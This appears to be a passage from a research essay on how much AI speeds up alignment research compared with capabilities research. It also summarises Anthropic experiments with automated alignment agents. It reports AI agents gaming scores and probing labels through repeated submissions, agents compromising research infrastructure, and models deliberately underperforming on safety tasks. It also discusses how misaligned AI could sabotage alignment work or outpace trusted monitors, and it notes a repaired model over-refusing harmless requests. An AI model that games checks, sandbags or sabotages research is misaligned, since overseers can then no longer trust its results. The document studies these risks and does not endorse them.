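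Models also fall short on some tasks that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two from METR's November update. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff did not consider any of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks resemble the conceptual work in a slow program more than debugging does.

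### Speedups so far

The most direct evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

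Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress has doubled and 80% of the increase comes from AI, then AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) says that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

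Kwa reached a similar figure by another route. From the eightfold increase in code, he estimated that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. With the exponent of 0.55 for researchers, this gives an overall speedup of about 1.7. He allowed for several reasons the increase in code might exaggerate the gain. For example, AI systems may write longer code for the same purpose, and researchers may ask for tools they wouldn't have written by hand.

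Surveys give higher and less reliable numbers. In March 2026, Anthropic's employees reported a median of four times their earlier output, and participants in a METR survey reported about twice. In a METR experiment in early 2025, AI made experienced programmers about 20% slower, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but METR (2026) reported in February that a newer version of the experiment gave unreliable results because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. METR (2026) also used a language model to estimate how much faster seven of its technical staff worked in January on tasks done with a coding agent. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, and METR treats them as a loose upper limit on the true productivity gain.

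The amount of AI labour is an even worse guide to the speedup. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, but it does not expect overall progress to rise in proportion, because the least automatable tasks become the bottleneck. Complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models, are one example. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports from OpenAI's November figures that agents failed at 75% of these tasks, though they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs.

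For a company that trains models, the best estimates of m in late 2026 are around 2. The speedup for a theoretical program could be higher or lower, depending on how many of its open problems are already precise enough to give to an AI system. The estimates are rising quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) A speedup of 2 today is therefore weak evidence against a speedup of 12 in a few years.

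### When the useful window opens and closes

The useful window L begins when AI gives a program a large speedup, which may build up gradually. Suppose a program runs at 2 times today's speed in the first year, 4 times in the second and 8 times in the third, after which transformative AI arrives. AI then adds 1 + 3 + 7 = 11 years of progress, 7 of them in the final year.

A period of much larger speedups could begin soon. Mowshowitz cites Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and automates nearly all of it by the end of that year. How long that period would last is a separate question. Davidson takes METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards.

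The window closes when transformative AI arrives, or earlier if people can no longer trust their AI systems to help. If it closes early, much of the speedup's benefit is lost, because the last stretch is the most productive. In the example above, a program that lost its AI help one year before the deadline would lose 7 of its 11 extra years.

A misaligned AI system would have a reason to hold back alignment research, because that research might let people detect and change its aims. It could work below its real ability, steer the research towards dead ends, withhold its best ideas, or alter an experiment so that a poor method appears to work. Greenblatt describes a scenario in which AI systems cure diseases and help industry grow while they sabotage alignment experiments and results, and people conclude that alignment has gone well. AI systems can also mislead researchers through unnoticed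 honest mistakes, but a system that intends to deceive can put errors where reviewers are least likely to look.

Checkable work gives only partial protection against deliberate underperformance. A proof checker will reject a false proof, but it cannot show that an AI system could have proved something more useful. Such underperformance would be especially hard to notice in slow theoretical research. If human researchers have been stuck on a problem for ten years, few people will be suspicious when an AI system gets stuck as well.

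A company may also have to restrict its AI researchers for reasons unrelated to alignment research. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with much tighter restrictions, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams reorganised their work. In August, OpenAI found early signs that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities and restricted it further. The share of computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, but greater use of other models made up for about 85% of the loss.

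This suggests that the speedup may shrink before it ends, because researchers who lose access to the strongest model can continue with a weaker one, at a lower m. If the company also stops training more capable systems because of the same distrust, the deadline comes later and the program loses less. The deadline would not change if a competitor continued without such restrictions.

### Why a slow takeoff helps

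Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. A slower takeoff leaves more time between the first systems that can do most of a program's work and the arrival of transformative AI, so L is longer. Forethought expects that a slow takeoff would let people use aligned or controlled human-level AI workers for an extended period. If full automation of AI research comes by the end of 2027, it expects people to have little time to use them before superintelligence arrives.

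The speed of takeoff depends on whether AI systems improve AI through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories. Software improves fastest and will probably be automated first, so an early takeoff is likely to be fast. A late takeoff suggests that each improvement was difficult or expensive, so further improvements would probably be slow as well. If the limits on dividing work and on computing power held back capabilities research, they would also slow takeoff. This would lengthen L, although the same limits would lower the top speed of AI research.

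A slow takeoff also helps people keep trusting their AI systems. Many plans for controlling a powerful model use a weaker, trusted one to watch it and check its work. Forethought argues that these plans will work less well if capabilities rise quickly, presumably because the trusted model would soon be too weak to understand the work it was checking. A fast takeoff could therefore shorten L both by bringing transformative AI closer and by ending trustworthy help before it arrives.

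L also depends on how much AI speeds up capabilities research. Suppose that, at today's speed of capabilities research, transformative AI would arrive four years after the first AI systems that can make an alignment program go 12 times as fast. The window lasts four years if capabilities research stays at today's speed, two years if it goes twice as fast, and four months if it also goes 12 times as fast.

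## Whether alignment research speeds up as much as capabilities research

If AI also speeds up capabilities research, transformative AI arrives sooner, so the deadline for alignment research should not be treated as fixed. Suppose transformative AI arrives once capabilities researchers have done K years of work at today's pace, and the alignment program needs W years of work at today's pace. If AI speeds up both by the same factor from the same moment, the speedups cancel out, as Heimersheim claimed. The program makes K years of progress before transformative AI arrives, and it still fails if W is greater than K.

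### The ratio of the two speedups

If K = 20, W = 30, and AI starts to speed up research after 12 years, capabilities researchers then have 8 years of work left and the alignment program has 18. To finish by the time they do, the program must speed up at least 18/8 = 2.25 times as much.

In general, suppose that from year S onwards AI multiplies the speed of the alignment program by m and the speed of capabilities research by c. The remaining capabilities work takes (K − S)/c years, and the program makes m(K − S)/c years of progress in that time. It finishes before transformative AI if

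m / c ≥ (W − S) / (K − S).

The later AI starts to speed up research, the higher this ratio has to be, because the program is ten years behind and has less time to catch up. If AI started to speed up both fields today, the program would have 30 years of work left and capabilities research would have 20, so a ratio of 1.5 would be enough. If the speedup started after 18 years, the program would have 12 years of work left and capabilities research would have 2, so the ratio would have to be 6.

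Only the ratio matters if AI can speed up every step. But some steps take a fixed amount of calendar time, such as the six months developers needed in an earlier example to apply a finished theory. The table shows how those six months affect the program with K = 20, W = 30 and S = 12.

| Capabilities speedup (c) | Time from first AI help to arrival | Alignment speedup needed | Alignment speedup needed if applying the theory takes six months |
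|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 years | 2.25 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 4 years | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 9.6 months | 22.5 | 60 |

When capabilities research goes ten times as fast, the six months take up most of the remaining time, and the required ratio rises from 2.25 to 6. The time people need to read and check results has the same effect. Equal acceleration therefore hurts an alignment program if some of its steps stay slow.

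### When the date stays fixed anyway

The fixed-deadline model still applies if something other than research sets the arrival date. Transformative AI might be held up by the time it takes to build chip factories and power stations, or to collect data from real-world processes that can't be sped up. Extra AI researchers would then not make it arrive sooner, so c would be about 1 and the program would get the full benefit of its own speedup.

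AI help seems to be speeding up capabilities research. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company reaches it when its models improve at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much, and AI research by AI systems is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in its stock market filing that it might soon reach this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic already has.

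Researchers disagree about how much of that acceleration comes from AI. METR put AI's share at about 80%. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. Once he counts this extra computing power separately, AI's share falls below half. By that estimate, if Anthropic's progress has become twice as fast, AI alone would have made it less than 1.5 times as fast.

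Computing power matters for the ratio because theoretical programs need little of it. Tadepalli, like Kwa, uses Greenblatt's formula for combining labour and computing power. Suppose AI multiplies research labour by ten in both fields and the supply of chips stays the same. Capabilities research then goes about 3.5 times as fast. A theoretical program that needs only labour could go up to ten times as fast, though probably less because some steps must be done in sequence. The ratio could therefore be as high as 2.8, which is more than the example requires. But if the company also obtains ten times as much computing power for its experiments, capabilities research goes ten times as fast too, and the ratio falls back to 1. A shortage of chips therefore favours a slow theoretical program, as long as the program can still get enough chips to run its AI researchers.

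A deliberate slowdown would help in a similar way. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. Paul Christiano, who heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). His reason is security, but the pause would also raise the ratio if companies kept using their existing models for alignment research.

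### A forecast for ten research areas

Jan Wehner, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has tried to forecast which kinds of AI research will speed up first. He wrote *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, the essay cited earlier for its definition of a tenfold speedup.

Wehner begins with two scenarios. In one, AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast in 2030 but gives alignment research a large speedup only in 2032. In the other, alignment research speeds up in 2030, while capabilities research depends on building more hardware and keeps its old pace until 2032. If these scenarios began at year 12 of the example above, whichever field sped up first would finish first. In the first scenario, capabilities researchers would finish their remaining 8 years of work in under ten months, more than a year before alignment researchers got much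 help. In the second, alignment researchers working ten times as fast would finish their 18 years of work in 1.8 years, before capabilities research had sped up at all.

To judge which scenario is more likely, Wehner chose five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research. His safety areas include some work that isn't strictly alignment, such as testing models for dangerous abilities. He scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher score means AI could speed up the area more easily, and took a weighted average. The table shows his weights and the average scores for safety and capabilities research.

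| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success and failure | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Little dependence on computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Routine engineering rather than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Commercial incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk that misaligned AI sabotages the work | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
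| Papers and code to train on | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

Capabilities research comes out ahead, and the individual areas barely overlap.

| Safety area | Score | Capabilities area | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 5.93 | Agent scaffolding (software that lets a model act as an agent) | 7.35 |
| AI control (limiting the harm an untrusted model can do) | 5.78 | Efficiency of training and inference | 7.09 |
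| Interpretability | 5.53 | Data generation | 6.22 |
| Scalable oversight (helping people judge work too hard for them) | 4.76 | Post-training | 6.21 |
| Alignment theory | 4.04 | Pre-training algorithms | 5.37 |

Wehner spent about a week on the forecast. For most factors he skimmed a sample of papers, read AI-written reports on the daily work in each area and chose a score. For the supply of training data he counted papers on Google Scholar, and for insight he had a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate ten papers per area. He also asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for scores and averaged them with his own, giving his own somewhat more weight. The two decimal places come from this averaging and are little indication of the scores' accuracy.

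Feedback accounts for nearly all of the gap between safety and capabilities. Without that factor, the averages would be 5.94 for safety and 6.02 for capabilities, because safety's low need for computing power roughly offsets its other disadvantages. The weight on computing power would have to rise from Wehner's 2.5 to about 5.4 to make the two sides equal.

Alignment theory has the lowest total despite a perfect 10 for needing little computing power. Without that factor, its score would be 1.6. Wehner gives it 1.38 for feedback and 1.50 for insight, since theorists find it very hard to tell whether they are making progress and depend on new ideas. These scores fit agent foundations well but are too pessimistic for a program with a backlog of precise conjectures, because a proof checker gives excellent feedback. If alignment theory matched the average feedback score of the capabilities areas,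 its total would rise to 5.82, above interpretability and pre-training algorithms. Bogdan Ionut Cirstea has suggested, as a non-expert impression, that mathematical safety research that automated mathematicians could extend may be among the easiest research for AI to accelerate.

Wehner acknowledges several weaknesses. The results are sensitive to the weights, which he is quite uncertain about. The model leaves out how easily researchers can divide the work, where people would slow it down, and whether researchers would move between areas as AI took over some of their tasks. It also doesn't account for the possibility that alignment problems get harder as models grow more capable. A general advance in AI might speed up all ten areas almost at once, which would make the order matter less.

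The scores rank the areas but do not estimate how much faster each will go, so dividing 5.21 by 6.45 does not give m/c. Averaging the capabilities areas may also mislead. Pre-training algorithms score lower than three of the five safety areas. If progress towards transformative AI depends on better pre-training, fast progress on agent scaffolding would not make up for slow progress on pre-training. Still, the forecast does not support the hope that a program in alignment theory will speed up 2.25 times as much as capabilities research without special effort.

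### Objections to the forecast

A commenter on the essay objected that Wehner had assumed capabilities research needs little taste or creativity. The commenter said this might be true of improving today's language models, but it was not true of inventing the transformer, the design behind them. Wehner agreed that his forecast would be much less relevant if transformative AI came from a new kind of system. The search for one would be more like alignment theory, with few clear signs of progress, so the two might speed up at similar rates.

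The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made two other objections. The first was about scheming, in which a misaligned AI system hides its aims and works against its developers. Shah argued that the systems may well not be scheming, so a forecast should give substantial probability to alignment research keeping pace with capabilities research. Wehner accepted that a better model would treat scheming and non-scheming systems separately, and he halved the weight he gave to scheming. He added, correctly, that removing the factor altogether would not change his conclusion, since the averages would then be 5.40 and 6.34.

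Shah's second objection was that capabilities research will become harder to measure. Suppose an AI system can do most tasks that take a week. To find out whether a change has improved it, researchers have to set it longer tasks and wait for the results, or find a quicker test that predicts them. Much alignment research could continue with tasks that take minutes or hours. Wehner, who had scored alignment and capabilities research almost equally on task length, said that Shah knew more about this and asked why capabilities tasks would be longer. Shah then decided that his point belonged under feedback quality, not task length.

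Another commenter, Ben West, asked whether safety research only seemed to need shorter tests because people had done less of it. Shah thought the difference was more fundamental, though he hesitated to call it inherent. The natural way to test whether an AI system is aligned is to give it enough power to take over and see what it does. Researchers could never run that test, so they have always used substitutes, many of which are quick.

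There is some evidence for Shah's view. Kinniment and colleagues report that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, but also that those capabilities are improving rapidly, so the difficulty has not yet held companies back much. AI agents also tend to finish long tasks several times faster than people, which shortens the wait. Shah exempted two of Wehner's five capabilities areas. Researchers trying to make a model more efficient to train or run can hold its abilities constant, and pre-training researchers can measure how well a model predicts text. Even if the other three areas had the lowest possible score for feedback, capabilities research would still come out slightly ahead in Wehner's model, by 5.41 to 5.21.

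Quick tests also help alignment research less than capabilities research if they measure the wrong thing. A company that misjudges a model's abilities will find out when customers use it and can try again, but a company that misjudges the model's aims may find out too late to correct them.

### Why automated experiments arrive together

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, expects automated alignment experiments to arrive at about the same time as automated capabilities research. An AI system that can plan a training run, carry it out and interpret the result can do so for a measure of honesty as well as one of coding ability. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, already used a general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.8, for such experiments. Cotton-Barratt sees little need for alignment researchers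 to speed up this kind of automation, because it will come anyway.

However, his category of experiments excludes the design of benchmarks and other measures, which he says is often the hardest part of experimental alignment research today. He counts that as conceptual work, which is harder to automate because there is no reliable sign of progress. AI systems might therefore be able to run vast numbers of alignment experiments before they can help much in deciding what to measure. This suggests a ratio of around 1 for a program made up mostly of experiments, or somewhat more if they need less computing power than capabilities experiments. The ratio would probably be below 1, at least at first, for a program that still needs definitions.

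Cotton-Barratt also describes direct alignment work, which aims to make a particular system more aligned rather than to learn something general. For example, AI systems could audit the data and tasks used to train a new model, or monitor it during training. This could keep the next few generations of models safe while a slow program was still unfinished. Cotton-Barratt doubts that anyone could be very confident in this work without better conceptual research, since a method that works on one generation may fail on the next. Optimising a poor measure of alignment could even do harm if developers' own judgement about how to train the system was better.

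### Who gets the AI labour

Even if AI systems are equally good at alignment and capabilities research, someone has to assign them to alignment. If companies keep alignment's share of their research labour constant, AI multiplies the labour in both fields by the same factor, and the ratio of the two speedups stays near 1.

A ratio of 2.25 would require only a minority of a company's AI labour. Suppose a company has 5% of its research labour on alignment when AI help begins. If progress in each field is proportional to labour, it would have to raise that share to about 11%. If progress grows only with the square root of labour, because researchers get in each other's way or repeat each other's work, it would have to raise it to about 21%.

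Competition makes even such a modest shift uncertain. The first company to have human-level AI researchers will probably be only months ahead of its closest rival, so it will have the same reason to favour capabilities research as it does today. Companies' record so far gives little evidence that they will make the shift. They can reply that today's models are not dangerous enough to justify it and that they will make it when their models are, which is possible.

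Incentives also affect what AI systems become good at. frmsaul (2026) points out in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that benchmarks for automated capabilities research already exist and that some data companies sell training tasks for it. Safety research has measurable tasks too, such as making a model resist attempts to bypass its safeguards. frmsaul wants researchers to turn more of these tasks into benchmarks so that AI systems improve as quickly at safety research as at capabilities research. People would still have to choose which measures were worth improving, but they would have more time to do it.

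Wehner suggests that companies give safety researchers a head start, for instance by using each new model only for safety research for its first month. In the example with K = 20 and W = 30, equal speedups leave the program ten years short. If AI makes the program ten times as fast and capabilities research stops during each head start, each one-month head start adds ten months of progress, so closing the gap would take twelve of them. It would take more if capabilities researchers kept working with older models during the head starts, as they probably would.

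Outsiders cannot easily tell how companies divide their AI labour. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate computing power, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, wants third parties to measure this allocation and hopes companies will become willing to devote more of their computing power to safety. Such figures would show whether alignment's share was rising if companies reported alignment separately from other research.

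Slow theoretical programs might not need AI companies' goodwill if their researchers could buy AI labour. In the comments on Nesov's 2025 essay, Nikola Jurkovic warned that AI agents would pursue a line of research only if a company's leaders, or agents they trusted, chose it. Jurkovic concluded that researchers should work on their credibility and on a widely accepted case for their program. John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, replied that company leaders would hardly matter, because no company was far ahead of the others or kept its best methods private for long. As long as one of them sold access to a model close to the best, he argued, outside researchers could use it on whatever they liked.

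Lucas Teixeira answered that the companies control the computing power. Once AI systems could automate research, companies would use much more of that power for their own projects, and outside efforts would fall behind. Finishing alignment research sooner would not help if catastrophic AI arrived sooner still. Wentworth doubted that every company would stop selling access to their models, since developing models and using them take different skills and it makes economic sense for organisations to specialise. He also doubted that a shortage of computing power would hold back alignment research at all, and called it "completely silly" to imagine progress in each field as a curve that depends on the computing power invested.

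Wentworth's last point is a fair warning about any model that measures research in years of work, especially for agent foundations. But Teixeira's point about relative speed holds whenever AI help brings transformative AI closer, regardless of those curves.

Access to models has become a more serious problem than Wentworth expected in 2025. Greenblatt's estimate of how companies would use their computing power supports Teixeira's view, and so do the limits on access that Resolution's founders expect. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, foresaw that once the best models became too useful for cyberattacks, companies might stop selling them or sell them only to large, vetted customers. Ruthenis also pointed out that a 90-day delay would matter much more when progress was fast.

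Suppose that outside researchers in the ratio model's example get useful AI help three months after capabilities researchers do. If capabilities research goes twice as fast, the required ratio rises only from 2.25 to about 2.4. If it goes ten times as fast, the ratio rises to about 3.2, because three months is almost a third of the remaining time. Ruthenis hoped that a company friendly to alignment research would arrange early access with a developer such as Anthropic and share it with a range of trusted researchers.

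## What AI researchers have achieved on measurable alignment problems

AI agents have already outperformed experienced researchers on some alignment problems, in experiments where every attempt got a numerical score within hours. The two most thorough experiments come from Anthropic, and the second avoids several weaknesses of the first.

### Weak models as teachers

In the first experiment, from April 2026, agents looked for better ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, chose this problem because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model stands in for the people. It labels a set of training examples, some of them wrongly, and the strong model learns from those labels. In the main task, a label says which of two chatbot replies is better. The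 score is the "performance gap recovered",

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 agent-hours in total, and reached 0.97. They shared findings and code through a forum, and the whole effort cost about $18,000. The researchers had expected some of the agents' successful ideas to fail. One method, which scored 0.75, discarded half the training examples. It was more likely to keep examples whose labels matched those of similar examples, and it used the strong model's internal representations to determine which examples were similar.

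The agents did better with a little human guidance. The researchers gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the experiment, agents without these directions soon settled on similar ideas and reached a bit less than three times the human score. More detailed guidance made results worse, because agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps could not adapt their plans to the idea they were testing.

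The score of 0.97 is probably inflated, because the agents could submit answers as often as they liked and so were in effect tuning their methods to the test. When Wen and colleagues tried the best method on other tasks, it scored 0.94 at judging maths answers but only 0.47 at judging code. The second-best method scored 0.75 on maths and made the results on code worse. They also tried one of the top methods on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, where it gained half a point, which could easily be noise. They suspect they applied it poorly, but also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data the agents started with.

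Some agents raised the score without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths question was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model pick that answer. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Agents also worked out correct labels by changing one answer at a time in their submissions and checking whether the score rose. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries, but they had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

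### Training ten failures out of a model

Chen and colleagues gave their agents a broader task in August 2026. The researchers chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that already had public benchmarks, and small open models (2 to 7 billion parameters) that still had plenty of room to improve.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise |
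| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or tool result |
| Power seeking | Does harm or acts covertly for needless advantage |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
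| Reward hacking | Pursues a measure of success at the expense of what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, four AI "librarians" first searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of known methods. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same cycle:

1. The agent reads the survey and the other agents' results, searches the web and ranks a few possible methods.
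2. It writes a short paper on its first choice, giving the reasoning, the training objective and the data. The paper contains no results, so the agent can't adjust its explanation to fit them later.
3. AI monitors compare the code with the paper. They reject the method if the two differ, if it uses benchmark data, or if it copies behaviour from a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
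5. A separate program tests the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the agent shares the score with the others.

On each benchmark, the score is the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method covers:

share of gap closed = (new result − old result) / (1 − old result).

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises uneven progress. With two benchmarks, a method that closed 80% of one gap and 20% of the other would score 40%, rather than the 50% a simple average would give. A method that left any benchmark unimproved would score zero.

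Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, with sycophancy at 26% and deception at 82%. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on an extra benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and appeared in almost every test with Petri, a tool that uses an AI model to create new scenarios meant to provoke the bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

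The variety of benchmarks seems to have mattered. In a separate run, a team of agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. An alignment problem with only one measure may therefore be a poor candidate for this kind of automation, even if scores on that measure are easy to raise.

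The methods had side effects that the experiment could not measure well. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general abilities, but their samples were too small to detect losses smaller than about 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten reported methods lowered the model's score for following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

Cheating was rarer than the earlier experiment might suggest. A monitor found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and none of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from those attempts. In most of the 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

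### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers for ideas. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For three of the seven, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

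Unlike the agents, the human researchers never saw how their ideas performed, so they could not fix a badly chosen setting or drop an approach that failed. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 methods, and picking the highest of so many noisy scores somewhat exaggerates it. On deception, human proposals closed 20% of the gap on average, against 85% for the agents' final methods across several runs. The best human proposal came much closer to the agents' best method, which Anthropic puts only 20% ahead. Both centered on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it does without pressure.

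The cost difference is easier to interpret. An agent used about $4 of model time per hour, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 a researcher earned for one idea that took eight hours. The agents' figure excludes GPU costs but covers around 150 tested methods, while the human figure includes no testing.

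Chen and colleagues ran 30 teams that each began with one of the human proposals and 30 that chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. Giving the five agents in a team five different human ideas made their methods more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. This seems to conflict with the earlier experiment, where different starting directions helped a great deal. One possible reason for the difference is that the later agents began with a literature survey, which already gave them many human ideas to choose from. They also stayed close to that literature, and on sycophancy 98% of their methods were versions of one published technique. The result suggests that agents can pick a good approach from an established field without much help, but a program that still lacks basic concepts has no established approaches to pick from.

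### Larger models and longer runs

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a weaker model could help align a stronger one. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours and just over 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5's training set had only about 2,400 examples, which Anthropic estimates made it roughly 15,000 times as efficient as the company's normal procedure. However, Sonnet 5 optimized directly for the audit score used in this comparison, while Anthropic's normal training has to cover much more than ten failures. Nobody tested whether the improvements would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

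In each of two week-long runs, twelve agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the best score rose from 11.2 after two hours to 17.1 after a day and 21.6 at the end of the week. On a 72-billion-parameter model, the agents reached their best score, 38.7, about halfway through the week, and another 112 attempts over the next 80 hours did not improve on it.

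The agents could have scored higher by making the models less useful. One version of the smaller model scored 48, more than twice the winning score, but it also refused more harmless requests. Chen and colleagues had expected this shortcut and set a limit on such refusals, so they rejected that version. For a less familiar problem, researchers might not know which shortcut to rule out.

### Benchmarks for safety research

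Other groups are turning more of safety research into scored tasks. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes a more rigid forerunner of the August system. The forerunner starts from one example of bad behaviour, generates similar cases and adjusts the training until the model handles them. It reduced one model's failure rate on an outside sycophancy test from 68% to 42%. The gains were much smaller on a second model, because the agent had to use 85% of the training data to preserve that model's other abilities.

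Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B that no longer refused harmful requests, and asked it to restore the model's safety. After 12 hours, the share of judgements that found harmful help in the model's answers to unseen questions had fallen from 71% to 0.2%, compared with 4% for Google's official release. But the repaired model refused about 7% of harmless requests, up from zero. This exceeded the experiment's limit of five points, although the model had stayed within that limit on the questions GPT-6.1 Sol used during development.

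Agents do less well when they have to find out how a model works. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as Portuguese text. The agent is given a concept and has to find the best-matching feature among about 131,000 by writing sample texts and checking which features respond. The best of ten agents scored 65.8 overall, compared with 85.6 for features chosen by experts.

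The agents came close to the experts at finding features that respond to the right texts and ignore similar ones, scoring up to 92.9 against the experts' 98.9. They were much worse at finding features that, when amplified, *cause* the model to write about the concept. The best agent scored 31.5, and the experts scored 57.8. This weakness matters for alignment because a feature that merely accompanies deception would be of limited use to someone trying to prevent it. Tan and colleagues also found that agents often misread their own measurements.

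Agents can also help make benchmarks. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a system in which a person states in one sentence what a benchmark should test, and an agent writes the tasks, reference solutions and marking criteria. Other agents then attempt the tasks, and an AI judge reviews the benchmark itself, including whether it is correct and useful and whether it measures what it is meant to.

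No large benchmark yet covers safety research as a whole. frmsaul, who has called for one, suggests it could also reveal when a model is deliberately underperforming. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra did this on safety research tasks. But some important questions are hard to turn into a score, such as whether a safety method that works today will keep working on more capable models.

### What this means for slow programs

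None of these experiments gives a value for m, the speedup of a whole program. Calculating m would require knowing how long people would have taken to get the same result. In the first Anthropic experiment, the two researchers stopped after seven days with less than a quarter of the agents' score. In the second, the researchers could not revise their ideas.

By Amdahl's law, even a very large speedup in testing shortens a project only modestly if people still spend much of their time choosing the problem, building the measures and checking the winning method. The August experiment took substantial preparation. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues manually read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses, and they used several benchmarks for each failure. Wen and colleagues expect evaluation design to replace the supply of ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research.

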